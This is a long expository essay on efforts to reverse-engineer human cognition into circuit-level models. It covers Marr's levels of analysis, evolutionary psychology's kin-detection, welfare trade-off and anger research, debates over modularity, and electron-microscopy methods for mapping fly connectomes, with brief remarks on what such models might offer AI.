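# Reverse-engineering human cognition into circuit-level models, and what such models could offer artificial intelligence

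## What it means to reverse-engineer a mind

Reverse engineering means working out how a device operates by examining and testing it, without the designer's plans. Engineers do this to competitors' products and to old software. Some psychologists and neuroscientists want to do it to the human mind, and to describe its mechanisms precisely enough to specify each one's inputs, computation and outputs. Their methods range from reasoning tests on volunteers to maps of the wiring in a fly's brain. Some of these researchers hope the results will help people build or control artificial intelligence (AI).

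An ambitious version of the goal comes from evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. In the handbook chapter *Conceptual Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (2005), two founders of the field, the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, proposed to map universal human nature. The map would be a set of tested, high-resolution models of the evolved mechanisms that make up that nature. Each model would first describe a mechanism's circuit logic: the information it takes in, how it combines that information and what it controls. The neural, developmental and genetic bases would come "eventually". Tooby and Cosmides restated the goal in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (2015), but still left the neural and genetic descriptions for the longer term. They thought that remaking the behavioural sciences along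 these lines might take the rest of the century.

They started with information because whether an action helps an animal depends on its circumstances. Running, in their example, helps an animal survive if it runs away from a lion but not if it runs towards one. Natural selection, the process by which inherited variants that leave more descendants spread through a population, could therefore only sort animals by the link between what they perceived and what they did. Brains make those links, so describing a brain in terms of information captures what it is for.

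Tooby and Cosmides argue that people carry out programs that helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not those programs do so today. They point out that men pay for sex that they hope will not produce a child, while sperm banks have to pay men to donate. On this account, predicting behaviour requires knowing the program itself, and it is not enough to assume that people act so as to leave as many descendants as possible.

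### Three things called a circuit

A brain computes with neurons, cells that collect signals from other cells and, when the combined signal is strong enough, send a brief electrical pulse (a spike) down a fibre. The pulse reaches other neurons at synapses, junctions where one cell usually releases a chemical, called a neurotransmitter, that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. An artificial neural network is loosely modelled on this arrangement. Each of its units is a number in a computer program, calculated by multiplying the values of other units by adjustable weights, adding the results and passing the sum through a simple function. Training gradually changes the weights to improve the network's outputs. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is such a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its units do not spike, and it has no counterpart to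 the brain's many types of cell.

Researchers use "circuit" for three different things, and mixing them up makes some results look stronger than they are. Circuit logic describes a computation without specifying which neurons perform it. A neural circuit is a group of connected biological neurons that perform a function. The knee-jerk reflex uses a very small one, in which a sensory neuron from the thigh muscle excites the motor neuron that contracts the same muscle. An artificial circuit is a part of an artificial neural network that performs an identifiable computation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced some of these inside a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Willison (2025), in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, singled out their finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

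Cosmides and Tooby (1995), in *From Function to Structure*, concluded that humans reliably develop "circuits" specialised for reasoning about social exchange, meaning cooperation between individuals for mutual benefit. Their evidence came from reasoning experiments, and the clinical studies that would look for the neural basis were still only planned. Their claim was therefore about a circuit logic, which many arrangements of neurons might carry out, though it could be mistaken for a claim about a particular patch of brain tissue.

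### Marr's three levels

The standard way of distinguishing such claims comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, and grew out of disappointment with earlier work on single neurons. In the 1950s and 1960s, recordings from single neurons seemed to explain behaviour directly. Horace Barlow had found cells in the frog's retina that fire most strongly in response to a small dark disc moving to and fro, the same stimulus that makes a frog turn, jump and snap. Marr shared the excitement, and in 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum, a brain region involved in learning movements. According to the theory, the cerebellum's regular wiring is a memory device in which each of 15 million cells of one type can learn more than 200 patterns.

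Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, still thought that something like this might be correct, but it bothered him that it gave no help to someone programming a mechanical arm. It suggested that the programmer would need a large, simple memory at some point, but didn't explain why or what to put in it. He decided that it lacked an account of the problem that the neurons solve. He proposed describing any information-processing device at three levels, which he explained with a supermarket cash register.

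The top level is the problem: what the device does, and why it does that and not something else. A cash register adds. Why does it not multiply? Marr's answer is that addition fits the rules that shoppers and shopkeepers expect a bill to follow:

- Buying nothing costs nothing.
- The order in which goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
- Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each makes no difference either.
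- A customer who buys an item and returns it for a refund has spent zero.

Marr took these rules to define addition, but their algebra alone does not. An operation that cubes two prices, adds the cubes and takes the cube root has all the same algebraic properties, yet it makes a $3 item and a $4 item come to about $4.50. The rule about piles, taken literally, excludes this operation, because a customer who paid for the two items separately would hand over $7. The definition therefore relies partly on facts about shopping.

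The level below the problem is the procedure, which consists of a way of writing the inputs and outputs and a series of steps that turns one into the other. A register might use decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. It might also use binary, in which thirty-seven is 100101, and reach the same total by different steps. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the transistors in the register. Marr also mentions a noughts-and-crosses player that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

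Marr called the levels loosely coupled. There is usually a wide choice at each level, although hardware favours some procedures over others. A brain has something like ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer of his day had about as many connections as logic gates, so the brain is better suited to doing many things at once. Choosing between the remaining possibilities takes the right kind of evidence. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio proposed first one procedure, and later another, by which the brain might match the left eye's image to the right eye's. Both solved the same problem, but experiments on what people see counted against the first and gave the best support for the second. Marr argued more generally that procedures which agree in ordinary conditions tend to fail in different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or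 withholds information.

Cosmides and Tooby drew a stronger conclusion from the scheme. They argued that no amount of knowledge about neurons and neurotransmitters will reveal which mental programs humans have, because millions of animal species run different programs on the same basic nerve tissue. The argument is strong for general facts about neurons but much weaker for a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which in a particular brain, because wiring differs between species.

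### Adaptations, by-products and noise

Marr's explanation of the cash register could stop at what people feel is appropriate, and one could also ask the register's designer. For the brain, Cosmides and Tooby put natural selection in the designer's place. They call a situation an adaptive problem if it recurred over many generations of ancestors and solving it affected reproduction. Examples include avoiding predators and telling kin from non-kin. An evolved program is a mental mechanism that has its present design because it solved such a problem.

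Many of an organism's features don't solve any problem. Tooby and Cosmides (1995), in *Mapping the Evolved Functional Organization of Mind and Brain*, sorted inherited features by origin into adaptations, by-products and noise. An adaptation spread because of what it did for its bearers. Bone, for example, contains calcium, which makes it hard and rigid. A by-product came along with an adaptation. Bone is white because calcium salts happen to be white, and the whiteness does nothing for the animal. Noise arose by chance and isn't coordinated with the rest of the design, like the positions of the flecks of colour in an eye. In the mind, Tooby and Cosmides count the programs for spoken language as an adaptation, because people without brain damage learn to speak or sign without explicit instruction. They count reading as a by-product, because it takes schooling and some cultures don't have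 it, and gene variants that cause dyslexia as noise.

The sorting matters because a brain offers an unlimited number of things to measure. Tooby and Cosmides point out that a hair dryer can also dry fruit, but someone who thought that was its purpose would have trouble making sense of its parts. They decide what a thing is for by looking at how well one function explains its features. Holding hot drinks explains why a ceramic mug insulates, does not melt, holds about eight ounces, lets a mouth reach the liquid and has a handle that stays cool. Use as a paperweight or pencil holder would not explain all these features, since a paperweight needs only to be heavy and a pencil holder needs no handle. Similarly, they count a trait as an adaptation if it has many features that suit an ancestral problem improbably well, if chance is unlikely to have produced them and if no other function explains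 them better. They acknowledge that this is a judgement of probability. It is much easier to make about a mug, whose parts are visible, than about a mental mechanism whose parts the researcher is still trying to infer.

Function can also guide the search for parts nobody has yet found. The researcher specifies a problem human ancestors faced and the information they could have used to solve it. The researcher then does a task analysis, listing the properties a program would need to solve the problem well, and runs experiments to test whether living people show those properties and whether another explanation fits the results better. Research on how people recognise their siblings used this method.

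Cosmides and Tooby accept that knowing the problem does not determine the program, but they hold that very few programs can solve any given adaptive problem, so a careful task analysis leaves a manageable number to test. This is hard to reconcile with Marr's view that there is a wide choice at every level. The number of possible programs probably depends on how much detail the problem includes. Many procedures can "add the prices", but fewer can "add the prices within a second, on battery power, and show the total in decimal". Researchers seldom know an ancestral problem in that much detail. Tooby and Cosmides answer the complaint that behaviour leaves no fossils by arguing that a good deal about ancestral life is certain anyway (people bled when wounded, caught parasites and had less healthy children if they mated with siblings), and that even an uncertain guess about the past can yield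 a hypothesis to test on people alive now. This is a fair defence of the method as a source of hypotheses, but it does not show that the surviving hypothesis is the only one that would have passed the tests.

### Predicting, simulating and emulating

A model can pass its tests and still capture very little of what happens inside the system it models. Someone who has seen a thousand receipts can roughly predict a cash register's total from the size of the basket. A pocket calculator simulates the register by producing the same total from the same prices, whatever steps it uses. To emulate an old mechanical register, a model would have to hold and carry digits the way the register does, so that a worn wheel in the model would produce the same wrong totals as a worn wheel in the machine.

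*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) adopts definitions that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions, matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Under these definitions, both can predict what a system will do, so predictive accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

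Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the writer's brain, so a great many different brains could have produced it. The researchers call this an information bottleneck.

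This thought experiment concerns one person's memories, whereas Tooby and Cosmides look for mechanisms that nearly everyone shares. That eases the bottleneck somewhat, because they can pool answers from many people. They can also choose the questions, while a diary's reader has only what the writer recorded. But test answers are outputs too, and two programs that have given the same answers to every question so far may still give different answers to the next one.

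Emulation also comes in degrees. Zanichelli and colleagues place models along seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the connections, the share of neurons in the model, whether connections change with experience and how finely the model tracks time. They reserve the term "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons. They also set a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation, but say that a model can meet it without being accurate, and that accuracy has to be checked separately against a real brain. A correct circuit logic is hard to place on this scale because it would reproduce the steps of a mental mechanism, which a simulation doesn't have to do, but would contain no biophysics.

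"High-resolution" models were an aspiration in 2005, and experts on brain emulation still disagree about whether a faithful copy needs to include every neuron, individual molecules or the rest of the body as well. It is also unclear what someone building an AI system could do with such a model. Zanichelli and colleagues report a hope that AI systems with a human-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. However, Marr could not use his theory of the cerebellum to program an arm, even though he thought the theory might well be right.

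## Inferring mental programs from behaviour

Researchers cannot directly observe how the mind responds to relatives, and it would be unethical to rearrange families to find out. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) therefore studied the question indirectly in *The architecture of human kin detection*. They used task analysis to derive predictions that other explanations of feelings towards family do not make, and tested these on more than 600 people.

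### From an ancestral problem to a prediction

Relatives posed two adaptive problems. One was whom to help. A gene can spread by making its bearer help others who carry it, and close relatives are more likely than strangers to do so. William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when selection favours such help, and *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* gives his condition as r > c/b, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their relatedness. For full siblings r is 0.5, so selection favours helping a full sibling when the benefit is more than twice the cost. The other problem was inbreeding. Everyone carries some gene variants that do harm only when a person inherits two copies. Siblings often carry the same ones, so their child would be far more likely to inherit two copies than a child of unrelated parents.

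A program that solved either problem would need to know who was related to whom, and nobody can see relatedness directly. Lieberman and colleagues argue that children could not learn which clues to trust, because checking a clue requires already knowing who the relatives are. What children are told is unreliable too, according to Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*. The word "aunt" covers both a parent's sister and the wife of a parent's brother. A mother is equally related to all her children, so she has no genetic interest in teaching a son to value his half-sister less than his full brother. These arguments suggest that evolution must have supplied at least one clue. They don't rule out learning others from it, and Sznycer and colleagues describe animals that may do this by learning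 what their nestmates look or smell like.

Lieberman and colleagues proposed two clues to who is a sibling. The first is seeing one's own mother care for a newborn, who among hunter-gatherers was very probably a sibling. They call this maternal perinatal association ("perinatal" means around the time of birth). Only older siblings can use it, because a younger child wasn't alive when the older one was a baby. The second clue, for younger siblings, is the number of years two children live together while their parents look after them. Hunter-gatherer bands split and merged, but mothers kept their own children close, so children who stayed together longer were more likely to be siblings.

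In the proposed procedure, one component registers whether the mother cared for the other child as a newborn, and another adds up the years of shared residence. A "kinship estimator" combines these into a kinship index, a stored estimate of how closely related each familiar person is. A high index makes someone more willing to help that person and more averse to sex with them. The mother's care is the better evidence, so the estimator should use the years of shared residence only when that evidence is unavailable.

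This last rule gives the most distinctive prediction. Years of shared residence should predict both helping and sexual aversion in people who never saw their mother caring for the sibling as a newborn, but should predict much less, or nothing, in people who did. If living together only made people fond of each other, it should affect older and younger siblings alike, and there would be no obvious reason for it to make sex repellent.

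### The sibling data

Participants listed their siblings, the years they had lived with each one before the age of 18, and how certain they were of having the same biological parents. They counted as having the mother cue if they had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and were certain that they shared a mother. One sample of 154 people, aged 16 to 21, reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to give that sibling a kidney. Another 186 people ranked 19 offences, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister, by how wrong they were. A third sample of 455 people rated their disgust at sexual contact with their own sibling, and most of them also ranked it among other acts. Women's ratings were so close to the maximum that Lieberman and colleagues analysed only the men's.

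The table gives the correlation between years of shared residence and each measure, with the number of sibling pairs in brackets. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Mother cue absent | Mother cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Helping (favours and kidney) | 0.41 (185) | 0.05 (102) |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47) | −0.01 (27) |
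| Sexual disgust, ranked | 0.33 (114) | −0.10 (129) |
| Sexual disgust, rated (men only) | 0.24 (156) | −0.18 (90) |

These correlations are modest. Even without the mother cue, shared residence accounts for only about 17% of the variation in helping and 6% of the variation in men's disgust ratings (the correlation squared). But the predicted contrast between the columns appears on all four measures. The mother cue significantly changed the effect of shared years on every measure except moral opposition, which had the fewest participants. People who had the mother cue were willing to help a sibling however briefly they had lived together, while those without it needed roughly 14 to 18 years together to reach the same level of willingness.

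Lieberman and colleagues also compared the two cues among people with younger siblings, the only group that could have both. In 128 of these sibling pairs, the correlation between the mother cue and helping fell from 0.32 to 0.22 after they controlled for shared years. The correlation between shared years and helping fell from 0.24 to 0.04 after they controlled for the mother cue.

They then considered rival explanations. Siblings who live together for a long time may come from more stable or more religious families, which may disapprove more strongly of incest. If so, years lived with a same-sex sibling should also predict disapproval, but the correlation was −0.01, in 30 people. Shared years also did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general.

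One result fits the theory less well. Among people without the mother cue, years with a sibling also predicted disapproval of incest between mother and son, with correlations of 0.30 for sex and 0.32 for marriage, compared with 0.27 and 0.39 for brother and sister. Lieberman and colleagues think the mother–son result is spurious, because children who live longer with a sibling also tend to live longer with their mother. That is plausible, but it would mean that another feature of family life can produce a correlation about as large as the ones that support the theory.

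The role of conscious belief is also less clear than the main article suggests. Among people with older step- or adoptive siblings, shared years still correlated with helping (0.38, in 22 pairs) and with men's disgust (0.47, in 16). Lieberman and colleagues concluded that the kin detection system prevails when it conflicts with belief. But everyone in these groups believed that there was no blood tie, so the result shows that shared years matter despite that belief, without showing which matters more. Shared years did predict sexual aversion better than belief did in the larger sample of younger siblings, but belief was the better predictor of helping. The correlation between belief and helping was 0.29 after removing the effect of years, while the correlation between years and helping was 0.12 after removing the effect of belief. The measure of the mother cue also includes a belief, since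 participants had to be certain that they shared a mother. But this combined measure predicted helping better than either of its components, which suggests that the cue is more than a belief about the mother.

These results support the diagram's estimator more strongly than its single kinship index. If each clue fed directly into helping and disgust, the clues' effects should add up. Instead, the mother cue cancelled the effect of shared years, which Lieberman and colleagues took as evidence for an estimator that combines the clues first. A simpler possibility is that people with the mother cue had already reached the top of the scale, so shared years could not raise their answers further. That might explain the kidney question, which most people answered near the maximum, but not the favours, which showed the same pattern although few people were near the limit. The evidence for a single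 kinship index is that helping and disgust respond to the clues in the same way, but two separate calculations that used the same clues by the same rule would give the same correlations.

### Later tests on siblings

Sznycer and colleagues, who included Lieberman, tested the helping half of the map in six samples from California, Hawaii, Dominica, Belgium and Argentina. Where the mother cue was absent, shared years correlated with helping at between 0.35 and 0.63 in five samples. In Argentina the correlation was 0.19, just short of significance. The Argentine survey asked only how far a sibling could count on the participant, and the average answer was 8.57 out of 9, which left little room to detect a correlation. Where the mother cue was present, all six correlations were slightly negative and none was significant. One of the Californian samples has the same age range, mean age and standard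 deviation as the 2007 helping sample, so the two probably overlap and only the other five samples look new.

The sample from Dominica is the most informative, because the other five consisted of university students. Sznycer and colleagues used interviews with 86 residents of a coastal village of about 600 people, where households of close kin often live side by side and most mothers breastfeed. One question was whether they would serve some or all of a sibling's jail sentence. The correlation was 0.35 in the 47 pairs without the mother cue. Sznycer and colleagues found no effect of seeing one's father with the newborn, though they warn that some of their comparisons were too small to detect one.

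Their data confirm that knowledge of kinship matters for helping. When they pooled the two student samples that had answered the favour and kidney questions, being a full sibling rather than a step-sibling raised the helping score by about as much as a whole childhood of living together. In the other pooled analysis, from California and Hawaii, it raised the score by about as much as seven or eight years of living together. Shared years and the mother cue still had independent effects in both analyses, but Cosmides and Tooby (2013), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, went too far when they wrote that the whole system appears to work independently of conscious beliefs.

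Evidence on sexual aversion is more mixed. The oldest comes from unrelated children who grew up together, either in the communal nurseries of Israeli kibbutzim or in Taiwanese families that adopted a girl as a future bride for their son. As Sznycer and colleagues recount, such pairs seldom married in Israel and had fewer children and more divorces in Taiwan, though other researchers have challenged these studies. A Belgian experiment by De Smet and others recorded women's facial muscle activity while they imagined sexual acts with a brother. Women who had lived longer with an older brother showed a stronger disgust response. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports that, in a small sample, years with a same-sex sibling affected disgust and moral judgement while years with an opposite-sex sibling did not, the reverse of the 2007 result.

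Researchers also disagree about timing. Lieberman and colleagues argued that the total number of shared years matters, not whether they fall in an early sensitive period. However, in people without the mother cue, that total correlated very strongly with the age at which they began living with the sibling (−0.79 to −0.92), so their data could hardly be used to separate the two effects. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found stronger aversion in men without the mother cue whose sisters were within about three years of their own age, and took this as support for a sensitive period. The estimator may therefore weight some years more heavily than others.

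### The welfare trade-off ratio

Kinship is only one reason for helping someone. A brother may have cheated you last week, and you can't both lend him money because he is your brother and refuse because he is a cheat. Cosmides and Tooby argue that the brain must combine such considerations into a single number for each person, which they call the welfare trade-off ratio. It is the weight you put on another person's welfare relative to your own. You help when

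ratio × benefit to the other person > cost to yourself.

Suppose driving a friend to the airport would take an hour that you value at $30 and save her a $50 taxi fare. If your ratio towards her is 0.2, her saving is worth $10 to you, so you stay at home. If it is 0.8, her saving is worth $40 to you, so you drive her. At 0.6, you would be indifferent. Replacing the ratio with relatedness turns the inequality into Hamilton's rule, but the ratio can be higher or lower than relatedness because friendship, past cheating and the other person's power to do harm also affect it.

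Cosmides and Tooby cite studies by Andrew Delton in which people repeatedly divided benefits between themselves and particular other people. The ratios implied by their choices differed between recipients but stayed very consistent for each one. A single number therefore summarises a person's choices towards someone quite well. The brain may not store that number, though, because a person could also choose consistently by working out afresh each time how much the recipient deserves.

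### Anger as bargaining

If other people's ratios towards you affect how well they treat you, you can gain by raising them. Aaron Sell, Tooby and Cosmides proposed that anger evolved to do this. On their account, anger starts when someone's action shows that they put too little weight on your welfare. It then leads you to threaten to hurt them or stop helping them unless they treat you better.

The inequality specifies which actions should cause anger. A selfish person imposes a cost on you when their benefit is greater than their ratio multiplied by your cost. If a colleague knowingly costs you $100 to gain $80, her ratio towards you must be below 0.8, which might still be quite high. If she does it to gain $5, the ratio must be below 0.05. The harm to you is the same, but you learn much more from the second action about how she is likely to treat you. Studies that Cosmides and Tooby cite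 found that a given cost makes people angrier when the other person imposed it for a small benefit. In Julian Lim's experiments, participants became angry at partners whose choices revealed a low ratio, and the angrier they were, the more they lowered their own ratio towards the partner.

The theory also predicts that people who can do more damage or withdraw more valuable benefits will anger more easily, because their threats work better. Sell and his colleagues used upper-body strength to measure men's ability to do damage, and attractiveness to measure women's ability to confer or withhold benefits. Cosmides and Tooby report that stronger men were more prone to anger, felt entitled to better treatment and won more of their conflicts than weaker men did, and that the same held for more attractive women. If anger were merely frustration, we would expect the opposite, since people who lose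 more conflicts have more to be frustrated about.

But these findings don't show that anyone inherited the program. A boy who is strong for his age might learn in the playground that losing his temper works, so a general ability to learn from rewards would produce the same correlation. The prediction about small and large benefits is harder to explain this way, though someone could also arrive at it by reasoning about other people's motives.

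### Alliances and race

People in the United States seem to notice a stranger's race automatically. Robert Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides reasoned that evolution could not have built a program for noticing race, because our hunter-gatherer ancestors travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone of a different race. Those ancestors did need to know who was allied with whom. Kurzban and his colleagues therefore proposed that people notice race as a by-product of a program that detects alliances from any visible feature that predicts them. If so, people should pay less attention to race when it stops predicting alliances.

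*Can Race Be Erased?* (2001) reports an experiment in which participants saw photographs of men from two rival teams, each paired with something the man had said in an argument between the teams. Both teams included black and white men. Participants then took a surprise test of who had said what. People who sort speakers into categories tend to confuse members of the same category, so their mistakes reveal the categories they used. When shirt colours made the teams easy to see, it took less than four minutes for mistakes to follow team membership much more and race much less.

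Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby extended the result in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin* (2014). Peaceful cooperation was enough to produce it, even without team colours. Cues to alliance reduced sorting by race but not by sex, which counts against the idea that participants simply had less attention to spare for everything else. This study shares two authors with the original, so it is not an independent check.

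Both experiments show that a few minutes of information about who cooperates with whom can weaken people's habit of categorising others by race, which had looked compulsory. The evolutionary argument led directly to this surprising finding. It is less certain that the effect requires a program specialised for alliances, because a general learner that tracked whatever currently predicts people's behaviour would also have switched from race to team. Such a learner should also stop categorising people by sex when sex predicts nothing, unless sex is so useful elsewhere that it is hard to ignore.

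Cosmides and Tooby describe related experiments on cooperation within a group. Participants distinguished members who failed to contribute from members who stole the group's resources, although both had broken a moral rule and taken something they owed to the others. Most theories of moral psychology would put both kinds of member in the same category.

### How much can anyone know about ancestors?

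All these maps rely on assumptions about ancestral life. Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, point out that the climate was unstable during the Pleistocene epoch, which ended about 10,000 years ago, and that people 150,000 years ago lived very differently from people 40,000 years ago. They also argue that human evolution did not stop with the hunter-gatherers. Selection may have changed as many as 10% of human genes in the past 50,000 years. If selection were as strong as biologists have typically measured in other species, a trait such as height could shift by one standard deviation in 25 generations.

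Cosmides and Tooby reply that simple traits that vary by degree can change quickly, but that a program with many coordinated parts takes thousands of years to assemble. This reply applies better to a program's overall design than to its settings. For example, selection could have changed how many years of shared residence the kinship estimator requires without producing a new estimator. The sibling map, however, depends on very few facts about the past, mainly that mothers nursed their babies and kept their children near them, which they did in any climate. The alliance map requires only that people cooperated in groups and rarely met anyone who looked very different. The anger map is a little more open to doubt because it depends on fighting ability having given ancestral men bargaining power over a long period, although strength gives an advantage in a fight under most conditions.

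The philosopher Subrena Smith raised a different objection in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2020). Even if researchers knew the ancestral problems, she argues, they would still have to show that a mechanism in people today descends from one in their ancestors and does the same job for the same reason. She calls this the matching problem. Researchers cannot test the ancestors, so they can study only one of the two mechanisms they need to compare. A present-day ability might instead come from learning, or from an older mechanism that has since taken on a new use.

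Kurzban's reply to earlier critics, recounted in *From computers to cultivation* (Barrett, Pollet and Stulp, 2014), also applies here. Biologists had found tiny interlocking gears on the legs of a jumping insect and concluded from images that the gears had evolved to synchronise the legs. They offered no evidence about genes or ancestors, and nobody objected. Kurzban asked why psychologists should have to meet a higher standard. Barrett and colleagues answer that gears are visible physical structures, whereas a psychologist infers a mental program from behaviour. Many different arrangements of neurons can produce the same behaviour, and perhaps many different procedures can too, so it is unclear what selection is supposed to have shaped.

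Evidence from other animals helps a little with the matching problem. Sznycer and colleagues report that Belding's ground squirrels that grew up together show little aggression towards each other whether or not they are related, so selection has built a similar solution elsewhere. This makes an evolved human program more likely but does not show that the human cues have the same origin. Smith's objection seems to me a good one against confident claims about history, but it weakens the maps much less as descriptions of living people. Even if it succeeds, shared years still predict helping only when the mother cue is absent, though the explanation of why would fail.

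### The dispute over modules

Cosmides and Tooby expect the mind to contain many specialised programs, since a good procedure for choosing food would be a poor one for choosing a mate. Critics call this view massive modularity. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had used "module" for perceptual systems that work largely independently of one another, and he thought that central abilities such as problem solving were not modular. Bolhuis and colleagues side with Fodor. They point out that a simple rule of associative learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, explains hundreds of experiments on animals as different as honeybees, goldfish and humans. They also note that many psychological processes involve widely spread parts of the brain.

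The second point fails because a specialised program need not occupy one patch of tissue. Barrett and colleagues, who are critics themselves, accept this. The first point is stronger, but Cosmides and Tooby don't deny that general mechanisms exist. They call it an open question how much of human learning is specialised, and they describe kin detection as a learning system that learns only who is related to whom.

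The best evidence for specialisation comes from a reasoning puzzle that Peter Wason devised. Participants see a rule of the form "if P then Q" and have to say which of four cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule has been broken. The correct choice is the P card and the not-Q card. For most rules, including rules about everyday matters, only 5% to 30% of people choose correctly. When the rule describes a social exchange ("if you borrow my car, you must fill the tank") and breaking it means cheating, 65% to 80% choose correctly. Cosmides and Tooby report that people do as well on strange social exchange rules as on familiar ones, and that the effect also appears among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon.

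Critics replied that people reason well about any rule that says what one may or must do. People do reason well about safety rules, such as wearing a mask when working with toxic gas. But brain damage can impair reasoning about cheating while leaving reasoning about safety intact, and people do badly on permission rules that concern neither. Cosmides, Tooby and Clark Barrett then tested one exchange rule under different circumstances. Participants looked for violations less often if the violators had made an innocent mistake, would not have gained the benefit, or could not easily have cheated. A general skill with permission rules would not obviously produce this pattern, since the rule stayed the same.

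The evolutionary psychologists David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz want to drop the term "modularity" altogether. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity* (2022), they argue that Fodor and evolutionary psychologists have been describing the mind at different levels. Fodor contrasts automatic modules with a central thinker who uses their output. Evolutionary psychologists are trying to describe mechanisms, and at that level the central thinker is made of mechanisms too, so the question of whether the mind is entirely modular has no useful answer. Separating the levels removes much confusion, but researchers still have to find out, for each ability, how specialised its mechanism is and how much of it comes from learning.

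### Does the evolutionary part add anything?

Barrett and colleagues also object that evolutionary psychology is not the alternative to ordinary cognitive psychology that its supporters promise. Cognitive psychologists already describe the mind as a system that processes information, and evolutionary psychologists add to this description a story about where the mind's programs came from.

Cosmides and Tooby would accept the first half of this, since they hold that the brain is a computer. They say that the evolutionary part tells researchers where to look. Cognitive psychologists had concentrated on how people acquire knowledge, and had said little about what drive a person satisfies by helping a brother or avoiding incest. The sibling study partly supports them. The task analysis produced the mother cue and the prediction that it would cancel the effect of shared years, although Edward Westermarck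 had suggested in 1891, without a computational theory, that growing up together dulls sexual attraction.

In another example, a test of visual attention, participants had to spot the one difference between two alternating photographs. They noticed changes to animals faster and more accurately than changes to vehicles, although vehicles are much more dangerous to a modern student. Someone who thought attention follows experience would have predicted the reverse, and might never have thought to compare the two.

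Once researchers have found an effect, though, they have little further need for the evolutionary explanation. Anyone can use the sibling map to predict how much people will help an older brother, whether or not they believe it evolved by natural selection. The method's value therefore depends on how often it leads to surprising predictions that turn out to be right, and counting only the successes would exaggerate that value.

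### How much detail the maps contain

In a caption for Edge's *Map Marathon*, Tooby describes the sibling diagram as "a map of the circuit logic of a neural system". The diagram does describe a circuit logic, but none of the evidence came from neurons. It has boxes for the two clues, the estimator, the kinship index and the two programs that the index controls. Another box, for additional clues, lists only facial resemblance and a group of immune-system genes that may affect body odour, each with a question mark.

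A programmer could turn the diagram into a rule: if the mother cue is present, set the index high; otherwise raise it with each shared year, until it reaches the same level after 14 to 18 years. But the programmer would have to invent many details, such as whether the index rises steadily or faster in early childhood, and what happens to it if the children separate for five years and then live together again. The lines that Lieberman and colleagues fitted to their data compare different people at one time rather than following the index in one child as the child grows.

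The map of the welfare trade-off ratio is the most mathematical of these maps because it includes an inequality, but it gives no formula for how kinship, past cheating and physical strength combine to set the ratio. The anger map adds two more quantities, a person's ability to harm others and their ability to benefit them, and doesn't specify how these combine either. At their most detailed, the maps specify only the kind of rule that combines the inputs. For example, the mother cue overrides shared years, whereas the three circumstances that affect the search for cheaters have additive effects.

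Evidence from the brain itself is scarce. Findings from the patients who could reason about safety but not about cheating, and from some brain imaging, suggest that the two abilities depend on partly different tissue. These findings do not show which neurons carry out either computation, or how.

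## Mapping the brain's wiring, and the comparison with the genome

To work out which neurons carry out a computation, researchers need to know how those neurons connect. A connectome maps these connections, and its supporters often compare it with the genome, an organism's full DNA sequence. The comparison also suits evolutionary psychologists, because a standard genome and a map of universal human nature would both describe a design that members of a species share.

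### How researchers make a connectome

The thinnest branches of a neuron are only tens of nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), too fine for an ordinary light microscope. Most projects therefore use electron microscopes on dead tissue. Researchers soak the brain in chemicals that preserve its structure, stain it and set it in resin.

They then photograph the tissue layer by layer. Simons Foundation's *The Connected Connectome* (2021) describes two methods, both from Janelia, a research campus in Virginia. Davi Bock's group cut a female fly's brain into thin sections and passed an electron beam through each one. Another Janelia team, FlyEM, scanned the surface of a block of tissue, shaved off a few nanometres with a beam of ions and scanned again. This second method is slower and costs more, but shows finer detail. Berg, Beckett and colleagues used it on the brain and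 nerve cord of a male fly (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, 2025). Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and recorded 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each 8 nanometres across, from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue.

Software aligns the images and traces the neurons. The male fly's tissue had to be cut into slabs before imaging, which left small gaps. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, a generative AI model filled the gaps so that the tissue looked continuous. A tracing program called a flood-filling network then started at one point inside a neuron and worked outwards, adding neighbouring voxels that it classified as part of the same cell. Other programs detected synapses, finding 46 million sites where a neuron releases its transmitter and 312 million sites that receive it. About 82% of the connections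 these programs reported were real, and they found about 81% of the real ones.

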